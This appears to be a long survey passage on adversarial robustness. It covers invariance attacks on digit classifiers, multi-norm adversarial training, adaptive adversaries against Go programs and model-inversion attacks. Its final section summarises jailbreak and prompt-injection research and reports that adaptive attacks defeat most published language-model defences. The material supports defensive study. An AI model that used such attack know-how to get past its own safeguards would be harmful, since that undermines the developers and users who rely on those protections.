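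Recent studies of vision transformers find a similar but less clear difference in frequency. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* compared PGD perturbations computed on standard and adversarially trained versions of ViT-B/16, an ImageNet transformer. The standard version depended less on high frequencies than a standard CIFAR-10 network did, but more on middle frequencies than the robust version did. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) likewise attributes the effect of adversarial examples on transformers to the examples' low and middle frequencies. Both studies measured attacks rather than accuracy in fog, so they don't settle whether current robust networks still have the weakness that Yin's group found in 2019.

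### When the picture changes and the answer doesn't

The attacks so far all try to change the network's answer. An invariance attack changes the image so that the right answer changes but the network's answer stays the same. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme example of a classifier that labels every image "3". It is perfectly robust to ordinary attacks, but an attacker can turn a 3 into any other digit and the classifier will still label it "3".

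A later example in the same paper is more realistic. Suppose a digit classifier begins by turning every pixel with a brightness above 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Most pixels in the MNIST digits are already close to 0 or 1, so this makes the classifier highly robust to ℓ∞ attacks. But an attacker can turn a 1 into a 4 by drawing a grey stroke with a brightness of 0.49. A person sees the stroke, but the classifier's first step deletes it.

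*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) developed this attack further. For each MNIST digit, the algorithm searches the training images of other digits, slightly rotated, shifted or resized, for a close match, then changes the original towards it. One version limits the number of pixels changed, and its successful images differed from the originals in about 26 of 784 pixels. Another limits how much each pixel can change, using an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

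Forty people labelled the altered images. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit. This happened for 55 of 100 images with the pixel limit, 21 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and 37 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. When one of the researchers altered images by hand with a budget of 0.4, 88% of the attacks succeeded.

Both papers report the same attack with the same success rates, but their comparisons with an undefended network differ. The table shows how often each network gave the new digit that people saw in the images where the attack succeeded.

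| Attack | Undefended network, 2019 paper | Undefended network, 2020 paper | ℓ∞-trained network, both papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 changed pixels | 54% | 80% | 56% |
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 | 0% | 33% | 0% |

In the 2019 paper, the ℓ∞-trained network does no worse than the undefended one. The large gap appears only with the 2020 paper's undefended network, a ResNet-18. The second row is also based on about 21 images, so 33% is about seven images.

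Tramèr and colleagues have better evidence from a series of networks that differ only in their ℓ∞ training budget, which ranged from 0 to 0.4. As the budget rose, the networks' labels for the altered digits matched people's labels less often. All the networks in the main comparison were 99% accurate on clean digits, so lower clean accuracy is unlikely to be the cause.

A correct mathematical proof of robustness does not protect a network from these changes. Zhang and colleagues had certified a network as at least 87% accurate under any ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.4. On 100 images from the automated attack with that budget, the network kept the original label 96% of the time, consistent with the proof, but its labels matched human labels on only 63% of the images. On the hand-made images, they matched 12% of the time. The proof relies on the assumption that no permitted perturbation changes the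 true class, which is false for many digits at 0.4.

Part of the explanation is therefore that the budget is too large. If a perturbation of size 0.3 can turn a particular 3 into a 5, a network that correctly labels the 3 and keeps that label for every perturbation up to 0.4 must get the 5 wrong. Reducing the budget removes this conflict but leaves the network exposed to larger changes that a person would ignore. The norm is also a poor guide to which changes matter. In one photograph used by Jacobsen and colleagues, replacing a tennis ball with a strawberry takes an ℓ2 perturbation of 23.2, while another perturbation of 24.3 is almost invisible. A network that kept its answer for every perturbation up to 24.3 would miss the change from ball to strawberry.

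The size of the budget explains only part of this. Tramèr's group found that even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 were more vulnerable to invariance attacks than undefended ones, although their training didn't require them to ignore changes as large as 0.3. The researchers suggest that such networks rely on overly robust features, which predict the label in the dataset but don't define the class. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps to predict an 8, even after a perturbation of 0.4. Rotating and shifting the training images made networks agree with people more often, but those trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

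The usual budgets are much smaller for colour photographs. Tramèr and colleagues suspected excessive invariance in CIFAR-10 defences trained at 32/255, four times the standard budget. But Bartoldson and colleagues found in a human study that even at the standard 8/255, some attacks made a picture look like another class.

### Attacks that use only the network's answer

Some attackers can submit images to a network but see only the label it returns. Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021), in *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword*, found that adversarial training helps less against these decision-only attacks than against white-box ones. The robust network still resists decision-only attacks better than the standard one.

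They measured the advantage by dividing the ℓ2 size of the perturbation needed to fool a robust ResNet-50 by the size needed to fool a standard one. With DeepFool, a white-box attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, the average size was 3.618 for the robust network and 0.209 for the standard one, a ratio of about 17. The ratio was lower for three decision-only attacks, tested on 300 photographs, and it rose as the attacker submitted more images.

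Rahmati's group attributes this to the shape of the boundary between classes. A decision-only attacker submits images close to the boundary and uses the labels the network returns to estimate which way the boundary faces. Adversarial training makes the boundary flatter, so the estimate is more accurate.

The lower ratio may also have a simpler explanation. An attacker with few attempts returns a perturbation far larger than necessary, especially against a standard network, whose nearest error is very close. In an invented example, the smallest successful perturbations are 0.2 for the standard network and 3.6 for the robust one, but an unfinished attack returns 5 and 15. The ratio then falls from 18 to 3 without any new weakness in the robust network. This would also explain why the ratio rises with more attempts.

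A comparison of two decision-only attacks better supports the idea of a flat boundary. GeoDA, which assumes that the boundary is nearly flat, and HopSkipJump needed perturbations of almost the same size against the standard network. Against the robust network, Rahmati and colleagues found that GeoDA needed much smaller perturbations than HopSkipJump with the same number of attempts. An attacker who knows that a network is robust can therefore choose a method that exploits its flatter boundary.

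## Can a network be trained against several kinds of attack, or unforeseen ones?

Adversarial training covers only the perturbations that the trainer includes, so the obvious remedy for its gaps is to include more of them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, compared two ways of doing this. Suppose there are n kinds of attack, each with its own set of permitted perturbations, Δ₁ to Δₙ. The average strategy finds the worst loss in each set and lowers their mean:

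min over θ of E[ (1/n) Σᵢ max over δ ∈ Δᵢ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The worst-case strategy lowers only the largest of them:

min over θ of E[ max over i of max over δ ∈ Δᵢ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The average and worst-case strategies both require running every attack on every image. If three attacks raise an image's loss to 0.4, 0.5 and 2.1, the average strategy trains on all three altered images, whose mean loss is 1.0, while the worst-case strategy trains only on the one with a loss of 2.1.

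The worst-case strategy suits defense against an attacker who picks the most effective kind of attack for each image. Researchers measure accuracy against such an attacker by pooling the attacks, as AutoAttack does, and call the result accuracy under the union of the sets.

Tramèr and Boneh trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10 against two pairs of attacks. One pair was an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 4/255 and an ℓ1 attack with a budget of about 7.8. The other was an ℓ∞ attack with the same budget and an attack using rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 test images under the union of each pair.

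| Training | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | ℓ∞ and rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The other attack only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Both, average strategy | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Both, worst-case strategy | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Ideal | 66.2% | 71.0% |

For a network facing two attacks, the ideal is the accuracy that a specialist, a network trained against only one attack, reaches on the harder of the two. A single network could match this only if defending against one attack did not lower its accuracy against the other. A network trained on both attacks did better than either specialist and came within about 5 points of the ideal.

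The networks trained on both attacks reached 100% accuracy on their training images, so they fall short only on new ones. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that these networks may memorize more because they fail to find features that withstand both attacks.

### Attacks that conflict

In some problems, such features don't exist. Tramèr and Boneh studied the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature and many weak ones. With the numbers used earlier, their theorem implies that every classifier has an error rate of at least 50%, no better than guessing, when averaged over an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.06 and an ℓ1 attack with a budget of 2.

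The ℓ∞ attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label, so that together they look like the other class, and leaves the strong feature alone. The ℓ1 attacker spends the whole budget on the strong feature, which turns +1 into −1 or the reverse. Compare an example labelled +1 after the ℓ∞ attack with one labelled −1 after the ℓ1 attack:

| | Strong feature | Each weak feature |
|---|---|---|
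| Label +1, ℓ∞ attack | +1 (95%) or −1 (5%) | −0.03 plus noise |
| Label −1, ℓ1 attack | +1 (95%) or −1 (5%) | −0.03 plus noise |

The rows are identical, so a classifier can't tell the two cases apart, and any answer that is right in one is wrong in the other. The same holds with the labels swapped. The error rates under the two attacks therefore add up to at least 100%, and a classifier that always answers +1 does as well as any other.

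This argument works only if each attacker's budget is large enough to make one group of features look like the opposite class. The weak features must also have independent, bell-shaped noise, and the strong feature must be small enough for the ℓ1 attacker to reverse.

A similar theorem covers ℓ∞ attacks and rotations. It assumes that the features lie on a grid, like pixels, and that a small rotation or shift can move the strong feature to any of N positions. A classifier that relies on this feature may fail when it moves, while one that ignores it is vulnerable to the ℓ∞ attack. The average error is at least 50% minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. For shifts of up to 3 pixels, N is only 49, so that term could be substantial.

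The conflicts are evidently much milder in photographs, at least at the budgets used in the CIFAR-10 experiment, where one network withstood both attacks on 61.1% of images. Tramèr and Boneh note that their distribution is far simpler than real data.

### One attack that switches between norms

Both strategies run a separate attack in each norm, and none of these attacks makes use of the perturbations that the other norms allow. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, merged them into one attack, multi steepest descent (MSD). At each step, MSD computes one candidate per norm p from the same current perturbation δₜ:

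δₚ = Πₚ( δₜ + stepₚ )

It keeps the candidate with the highest loss and continues from there, so a single attack can take an ℓ∞ step, then an ℓ1 step, then another ℓ∞ step.

The candidates differ because the direction that raises the loss most depends on the norm. For the grey image with gradients of +0.30, −0.02 and +1.10, an ℓ∞ step moves all three pixels by the same amount, while an ℓ2 step moves them in proportion to their gradients. An ℓ1 step moves only the third pixel, because changing that pixel raises the loss most per unit of budget. Changing one pixel at a time is slow on real images, so both research groups change several of the most sensitive pixels at once.

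Maini and colleagues trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.03 in ℓ∞ (just under 8/255), 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1:

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| ℓ1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Worst-case strategy | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
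| Average strategy | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Compared with the ℓ∞ specialist, MSD is 2.7 points less accurate under ℓ∞ attacks and 2.2 points less accurate on clean inputs, but three times as accurate under the union. It also beats the ℓ2 specialist under ℓ2 attacks. The ℓ1 specialist is a poor baseline because it learned to resist gradient-based ℓ1 attacks but failed against gradient-free ones.

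The MSD network's accuracy under the union is only one point below its ℓ∞ accuracy, so almost every image that survives the ℓ∞ attacks survives the others too. Tramèr and Boneh saw the same in their networks and suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the attack.

The two simpler strategies are unreliable. The average strategy did better than the worst-case one on CIFAR-10 but worse on MNIST digits, where accuracy under the union of attacks was 34.9% for the average strategy, 42.1% for the worst-case strategy and 58.4% for MSD. Maini's group tried many training settings on MNIST, and the worst-case strategy exceeded 40% in only a tenth of them, while MSD exceeded 50% in about 40% of its runs. The tests did not include AutoAttack, so all these figures may be somewhat too high.

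Much of the difficulty on MNIST comes from gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh found that networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks on digits learn to ignore any pixel brightness below the attack budget. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can raise a black pixel above that threshold, but the gradient is zero below it, so PGD fails to find the attack.

When the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks fail during training on several norms, the loss falls without any gain in robustness to them. A network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks had a lower loss under gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks than the networks trained against those attacks. Adding norms to training therefore helps only if the attack in each norm keeps working as the network changes.

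### Defending against attacks that nobody listed

Perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi proposed in 2020, replaces the list of attacks with a single broad set. The trainer permits any change that leaves the picture looking similar, and a neural network measures the similarity. If φ(x) stands for that network's internal responses to an image x, suitably scaled, the permitted set is

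Δ = { δ : ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ ≤ ε }

A slight rotation or change of tint can be small by this measure even though it is very large in every norm. One set can therefore contain changes that would otherwise need separate attacks.

The approach depends on how closely the measuring network matches human perception. Where they differ, training either includes changes that a person would notice or omits changes that a person would miss. The network can also have adversarial weaknesses, so an invisible perturbation may alter its responses enough to fall outside the set. Heavy fog may fall outside too because it is plainly visible, even though people can still recognize the object. The computation is also harder because this set has no simple projection like the clipping of pixel values used for ℓ∞.

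The MultiRobustBench results show that training was far from protecting networks against every attack. Talluri points out that average accuracy across the benchmark's attacks can improve while accuracy against the worst-case attack stays below random guessing. MultiRobustBench offered no training method to close that gap.

Some of the same researchers have since pursued a more modest aim: updating the network as new attacks become known. A network that trains only on the latest attack may lose its robustness to earlier ones. Continual robust training, as Talluri describes it, counters this with an extra term that acts on the network's raw scores. Such a term can help against both old and new attacks, because the network still classifies an image correctly if an attack moves every score by less than half the correct class's lead over the next-highest score.

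According to Talluri, the method retained robustness to earlier attacks in tests with more than 100 attack combinations. But those attacks came from a fixed collection, and nothing guarantees robustness to other kinds of attack. The defender is also exposed from the first use of a new attack until the update is ready.

### Telling the network the budget

Even within one norm, a trainer may not know how large a perturbation to prepare for. Maini's group fixed the budget for each norm in advance, as did Tramèr and Boneh, whereas the network in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* takes the budget as a second input. A small added network converts the budget ε into a scale Γ(ε) and a shift B(ε) for each channel, one of the grids of numbers that a convolutional layer produces:

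adjusted channel = (1 + Γ(ε)) · F(x) + B(ε)

F(x) is the channel's usual output. During training, each image gets a random budget between 0 and 8/255 and an attack of that size. The method adds 4.6% more weights to a ResNet-18.

The table compares this conditioned ResNet-18 with five specialists on CIFAR-10. Each specialist is tested at the budget it trained on, and the conditioned network receives the true budget.

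| Test budget | Specialist, PGD | Conditioned, PGD | Specialist, AutoAttack | Conditioned, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 95.1% | 93.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| 1/255 | 86.8% | 87.5% | 83.7% | 84.3% |
| 2/255 | 79.3% | 80.5% | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| 4/255 | 65.5% | 66.4% | 56.1% | 54.7% |
| 8/255 | 43.1% | 45.2% | 31.3% | 25.3% |

Under 20 steps of PGD, the single conditioned network beats every specialist except the one trained on clean images. Under AutoAttack, it falls behind the specialists from 2/255 upwards and trails by 6 points at 8/255. With a WideResNet-28-10, the gap at 8/255 is 13 points (24.5% compared with 37.5%). These results contradict the paper's claim that the conditioned network matches or surpasses the best specialist at every budget under every attack tested. The specialists aren't strong either, since Pan lists 44.33% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 with ordinary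 PGD training at almost the same budget.

The conditioned network seems to compare better with the specialists when the budget it is given doesn't match the attack's, though these results come only from PGD attacks. Under an attack at 4/255, a specialist trained at 8/255 has 65.7% accuracy, and the conditioned network set to 8/255 has 69.8%. Under an attack at 8/255, a specialist trained at 1/255 has 20.5% accuracy, and the conditioned network set to 1/255 has 22.2%.

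Choosing the setting is a serious problem because the defender doesn't know the attacker's budget. If the defender sets it to 0 and the attacker uses 8/255, accuracy drops to 11.7%. Always setting it to 8/255 is safer but lowers clean accuracy from 93.9% to 87.4%. The researchers leave estimating the budget from the image to future work.

### Input cleaning in norms it wasn't tuned on

Purifiers, which try to restore a natural-looking image, don't in principle need to know the attacks in advance. Those in *AMRM-Pure* use a network that hides patches of an image and reconstructs them from the remaining ones. Adversarial perturbations make the reconstruction worse, so the purifiers change the image in small gradient steps that lower the reconstruction error, in effect using PGD as a defense.

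The best version is also fine-tuned on ℓ∞ attacks against the purifier and classifier together. On CIFAR-10, it scored 62.13% against ℓ∞ attacks at the usual budget of 8/255, 73.57% against ℓ2 attacks and 65.11% against ℓ1 attacks. Without the fine-tuning, the same purifier scored 50.57% in ℓ∞ and 64.53% in ℓ2. Tuning on ℓ∞ attacks added 11.6 points in ℓ∞ and 9.0 in ℓ2, so most of the benefit seems to carry over to ℓ2.

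How far these scores can be trusted depends on the attacks. The main ℓ∞ and ℓ2 test was adaptive in important respects. It took 200 PGD steps, computed the gradient exactly through the purifier and averaged it over 20 random runs. The researchers also designed an attack specifically for this defence. It tries to cause a wrong answer while keeping the reconstruction error low, so that the purifier has little to correct, but it was weaker than the main attack.

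The ℓ1 figure has less support, because the researchers name no attack in the part of the paper that reports it. This defence's measured accuracy depends heavily on the attack. In ℓ∞, it was 85.41% when the attacker approximated the purifier's gradient (BPDA), 23 points higher than with exact gradients. AutoAttack gave 75.83%, above the 73.71% of the leaderboard's record network. The researchers use the 75.83% figure to compare the purifier with adversarially trained networks, although their own PGD test had already given a lower one.

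The paper also gives two ℓ2 scores for what appears to be the same test with a larger classifier, 69.57% in one table and 75.50% in another, with no clear reason for the difference. All its scores are averages over five random seeds, but an attacker who can resubmit an image needs only one success. Talluri's review lists testing each image only once as one cause of inflated scores for earlier diffusion-based purifiers. The 65.11% is therefore promising but still needs to be tested with an independent attack in the ℓ1 norm.

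### The price of breadth

The average and worst-case strategies multiply the compute needed for training by the number of attacks. With three norms and ten PGD steps in each, training requires 30 attack gradients per image instead of ten. MSD computes one gradient per step and derives all three candidates from it, though it still has to evaluate the loss of each. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) proposes stochastic adversarial training, which needs less compute and is based on the conjecture that training must cover all the kinds of attack but needn't use them all at once.

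Purifiers move much of the computation from training to use. The best version in *AMRM-Pure* takes about 30 seconds to process a batch of 32 CIFAR-10 images on one graphics processor, and about a minute for the same number of ImageNet photographs.

More computation doesn't remove the dependence on a list, because an attacker can combine the attacks that are on it. Tramèr and Boneh tested their worst-case networks against an attacker who spends a fraction β of one budget and the remaining 1 − β of the other:

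| Dataset and attacks | Accuracy under the union | Accuracy under mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotations | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotations | 83.8% | 62.6% |

Splitting an attack between two norms adds little, as expected if the network is nearly linear around the image. If the full ℓ∞ budget lowers the correct class's lead by 3 and the full ℓ1 budget lowers it by 2, using half of each budget lowers it by at most 2.5, less than the full ℓ∞ budget does alone.

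Rotations don't follow this rule. In the toy problem, an attacker can hide the strong feature nearly as well with half the range of positions as with the full range, which leaves half the ℓ∞ budget for the other features. A trainer could add such mixtures to the list, but with ten kinds of attack there would be 45 pairs to add.

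## Does the same pattern appear outside image classification?

The parts of an attack on an image classifier have rough counterparts in other systems:

| System | What the attacker chooses | Limit on the attacker | Fixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | A perturbation | A norm and a budget | AutoAttack |
| Go program | Its own moves | The rules of Go, and the compute for training | An opponent trained earlier and then frozen |
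| Face classifier that may leak its training photographs | The input to an image generator | What the generator can draw | A published attack with its published settings |
| Language model with safeguards | Text | Usually none | A list of prompts written in advance |

### Go programs

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Before each move it searches ahead, and the amount of search, counted in visits, largely determines how well it plays. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights or gradients.

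The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. Wang's group then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and this adversary lost all 1,000 games. But a new adversary, trained against the defended program, won 95.7% of 1,052 games. In those games KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players.

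The new adversary uses a cyclic attack, in which it gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The adversary plays badly and loses to human amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a particular weakness.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using cyclic positions as starting points for a small share of its training games, 0.08% at first. By May 2023, KataGo beat the old adversary in all 50 test games. After Wang's group trained that adversary further against the new KataGo, the adversary won 47% of 400 games.

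Some of the same researchers then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024). They tried later versions of KataGo with more training on cyclic positions, a KataGo that had gone through nine rounds of attack and defence, and a new program built on a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. They expected Go to be a favourable case because the programs are far better than people, the attacker can only make legal moves, and playing well in general doesn't inherently conflict with playing well against an adversary.

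The table combines both studies. The figures in brackets are the defended program's visits per move, where the researchers give them.

| Defended program | Old adversary's win rate | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, barred from early passes | 0% | 95.7% (4,096) |
| KataGo, trained on cyclic positions, May 2023 | 0% (32) | 47% (4,096) |
| KataGo, trained on cyclic positions, December 2023 | 0% | 65% (4,096) |
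| KataGo, after nine rounds | under 5% (256) | 42% (65,536) |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

More search makes these programs harder to beat. In the three rows that give search settings for both adversaries, the program searched far more against the new one, so the difference at equal settings would probably be even larger.

Most of the new adversaries still used cyclic attacks, with slightly different shapes. People find these variants similar and equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's training on one shape did not generalize well to the next. One adversary used an unrelated attack that makes the December 2023 version give away two stones for no good reason, and it won 91% of games at 512 visits. KataGo's developer added positions from the new attacks to the training data in February 2024. By May, another cyclic adversary was winning 56% of games, even at 65,536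 visits.

In each of the nine rounds, KataGo trained partly against the latest adversary, which then trained against the improved KataGo. The final version of KataGo reliably beat all the earlier adversaries. When Tseng and colleagues trained a separate adversary against it, that adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The last adversary in the series won 42% even at 65,536 visits, so someone who had tested with only the separate adversary might have wrongly concluded that 4,096 visits made the program nearly safe. As with image classifiers, even a freshly trained attack gives only an upper bound on robustness.

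Transferred attacks also made programs look more robust than they were. The vision transformer lost only 2.5% of games to the adversary trained on KataGo, and two other strong programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, lost 6.1% and 3.5%. Yet people who learned the cyclic strategy have beaten both Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo with it, and a human expert could also repeat the attack on the vision transformer. The adversary rarely won against these programs because it was tuned to KataGo, choosing its moves by predicting KataGo's replies.

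Go has no natural ε, because a strange position can be just as legal as a common one. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose three other standards. A robust program shouldn't make game-losing blunders that a person would avoid, an adversary that beats it should take a lot of compute to train, and the program should be able to overcome its weaknesses by searching more. The defences helped by the second standard, since the new adversaries were harder to train, but the last adversary in the nine-round series still used only 26% as much training compute as the program it attacked.

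### Reconstructing training photographs

In a model-inversion attack, the attacker has the weights of a face-recognition classifier and tries to recover what a person in the classifier's private training data looks like. A common method is the Plug-and-Play Attack (PPA). The attacker uses 50 gradient steps to adjust the input to an image generator, trained on other people's faces, until the classifier labels the generated face as the chosen person. A separate classifier then checks whether the face looks like that person.

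Defences against model inversion are meant to prevent these reconstructions. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, tested whether such defences remove the information or only obstruct PPA. They compared 13 ways of training a classifier, using two sets of celebrity photographs and two architectures. They kept the trained classifiers and the generator fixed, and changed only PPA's loss function and its learning rate, which they raised tenfold.

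One of their two replacement losses avoids the vanishing gradient of cross-entropy, as AutoAttack's ratio loss also does. Under cross-entropy, the size of the gradient on the chosen person's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives that person, so at p = 0.999 it is only 0.001. The replacement loss raises the target from 1 to about 1.05, so the gradient at the same p is about 0.051 and can't reach zero however confident the classifier becomes.

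The table shows the share of reconstructions that the judge matched to the right person, for ResNet-152 classifiers trained on FaceScrub, a dataset of face images of 530 celebrities. The last column gives the best result among standard PPA and the two modified versions.

| Training | What the defence does | Standard PPA | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| NegLS | Makes the classifier overconfident | 10.5% | 69.2% |
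| TL-DMI | Trains only the deeper layers on private photographs | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| MID | Limits how much the features reveal about the image | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| Trap-MID | Plants a false shortcut for the attack to follow | 40.1% | 87.3% |

Under the modified attacks, Trap-MID leaks more than the undefended classifier does under standard PPA, and NegLS's apparent advantage shrinks from 72 points to 28. NegLS's designers had tested PPA with a higher learning rate and with cross-entropy loss, but never with both together, as Smith and colleagues point out. Combining the two raises NegLS's leakage to 46.7%, and using the loss with a target probability above 1 raises it to 69.2%.

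Leakage rose for 25 of the 26 combinations of training method and dataset with this architecture. Some increase was likely because the best of three attacks can't be weaker than the first, but the increases are often large. The modified attacks are only mildly adaptive, since Smith and colleagues applied the same two versions to every classifier instead of designing one for each defence. A more determined attacker might recover more.

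NegLS was much more effective on the other dataset, CelebA. Its leakage rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%, while the undefended classifier's rose from 45.9% to 69.5%, so the defence looked better against the modified attack than against the original. The effect of the modifications also depends on the attack. When the researchers applied them to a second attack, IF-GMI, leakage on FaceScrub rose for only three of the 13 classifiers. One was NegLS, where it rose from 8.7% to 53.2%. On the other ten, the modified versions did worse than the original. The evidence against NegLS on FaceScrub is therefore strong, but no single modified attack suits every case.

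The measured leakage also depends on the judge. Smith and colleagues showed the same reconstructions to two versions of the judging classifier, one trained normally and one adversarially. They compared an undefended face classifier with one trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255:

| Face classifier under attack | Standard judge | Robust judge |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 46.3% |
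| Adversarially trained | 43.0% | 90.1% |

Adversarial training roughly halves the leakage according to the standard judge's labels, but nearly doubles it according to the robust judge's. Both judges are good at recognizing real photographs of these people (96.9% and 93.3% accuracy), so their accuracy doesn't settle which to trust. A third measure, the distance between faces according to another network, gives similar results for the two classifiers. A likely reason for the reversal is that each judge more easily recognizes faces containing the kind of features it uses.

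Smith and colleagues conclude that adversarial robustness tends to reduce privacy, because a robust classifier relies on visible features that a generator can draw. They used 16 classifiers to fit a formula that predicts leakage from clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, then tested it on 32 others. Its fit (pseudo-R², where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.598 with standard PPA and the standard judge to 0.740 with the modified attacks and the robust judge. Changing only the judge raised it to 0.701, which is most of the improvement. The robust judge may be biased towards reconstructions from robust classifiers, so part of the relationship could come from the measurement.

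### Language-model safeguards

Safeguards on language models mainly address jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to produce content that its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, an outsider puts instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page, to make it act against its user's interests. Researchers often test safeguards with a fixed collection of prompts that worked on earlier models. This is close to a transfer attack, since nobody has adjusted the prompts to the model under test.

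*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For two defences that add or repeat instructions to keep the model on its task, attack success rates were as low as 1% with a benchmark's fixed attacks and above 95% with an adaptive attack. The paper also reports a contest in which more than 500 human attackers succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

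Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure where they could, so their figures aren't a ranking of the defences. They gave the attacker a large amount of compute because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how efficiently. They checked the successful attacks by hand, so errors in automatic scoring are unlikely to explain the results.

Running a general attack method afresh on the defended model, much as AutoAttack does for images, is a middle option between using a fixed list and designing an attack for one defence. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) takes this approach with a model trained against an attacking model that learns alongside it. It reports that three established attack methods succeeded 45% to 62% of the time on the original model and 7% to 25% on the trained one. That is a substantial improvement, but the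 defence's own designers ran these tests, and none of the three methods was built to defeat this defence.

Commercial models also resist fixed attacks better than adaptive ones, though the success rates are much lower. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that fixed campaigns of 50,000 attempts succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded in a few per cent of cases. These rates aren't comparable with the 90% above, because the systems and tests differed.

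Some defences against prompt injection restrict an assistant's actions instead of trying to recognize malicious text. For example, if an assistant may send email only to addresses that its user has supplied, a web page can't add a recipient, however persuasive it is. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark whose attacker adapts to the defence in place, found the strongest robustness in two defences of this type, CaMeL and ROPE, which restrict where the details of an action may come from. These restrictions apply however an attack is worded, so they don't depend on anticipating the wording as a detector does. However, they protect only the actions they cover, and the benchmark's figures come from single runs.

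### Attacks without a budget or a label

An image attack's budget limits how far the altered image can be from the clean one. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why jailbreaks have no equivalent limit. Turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack, so researchers require the altered image to stay close to the original. But a model should never produce certain content, whatever the prompt, so it doesn't matter whether a jailbreak is close to some harmless prompt. Without an agreed limit, two teams can't easily tell whether they set equally strict limits on their attackers.

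A standard test suite is also harder to build for language models. Gradient methods work well on pixels, which can change by tiny amounts, but less well on text, which changes in whole words or parts of words. According to Rando and colleagues, human experts still find better attacks on language models than automated methods do. A language-model counterpart to AutoAttack would therefore miss more of the attacks a real attacker could find than AutoAttack does on image classifiers.

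It is also harder to tell whether a jailbreak succeeded than whether a Go program lost or a classifier mislabelled an image, because someone has to decide whether the answer is harmful. Researchers usually leave this decision to another language model. Rando and colleagues list several problems with that. Many such judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if its content is useless. Attackers can also fool the judge. And if a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, the two will tend to miss the same harmful answers, which inflates the defence's score.

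*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven fairly small language models under five families of attack and found that their ranking depended on which judge decided whether an attack had succeeded.

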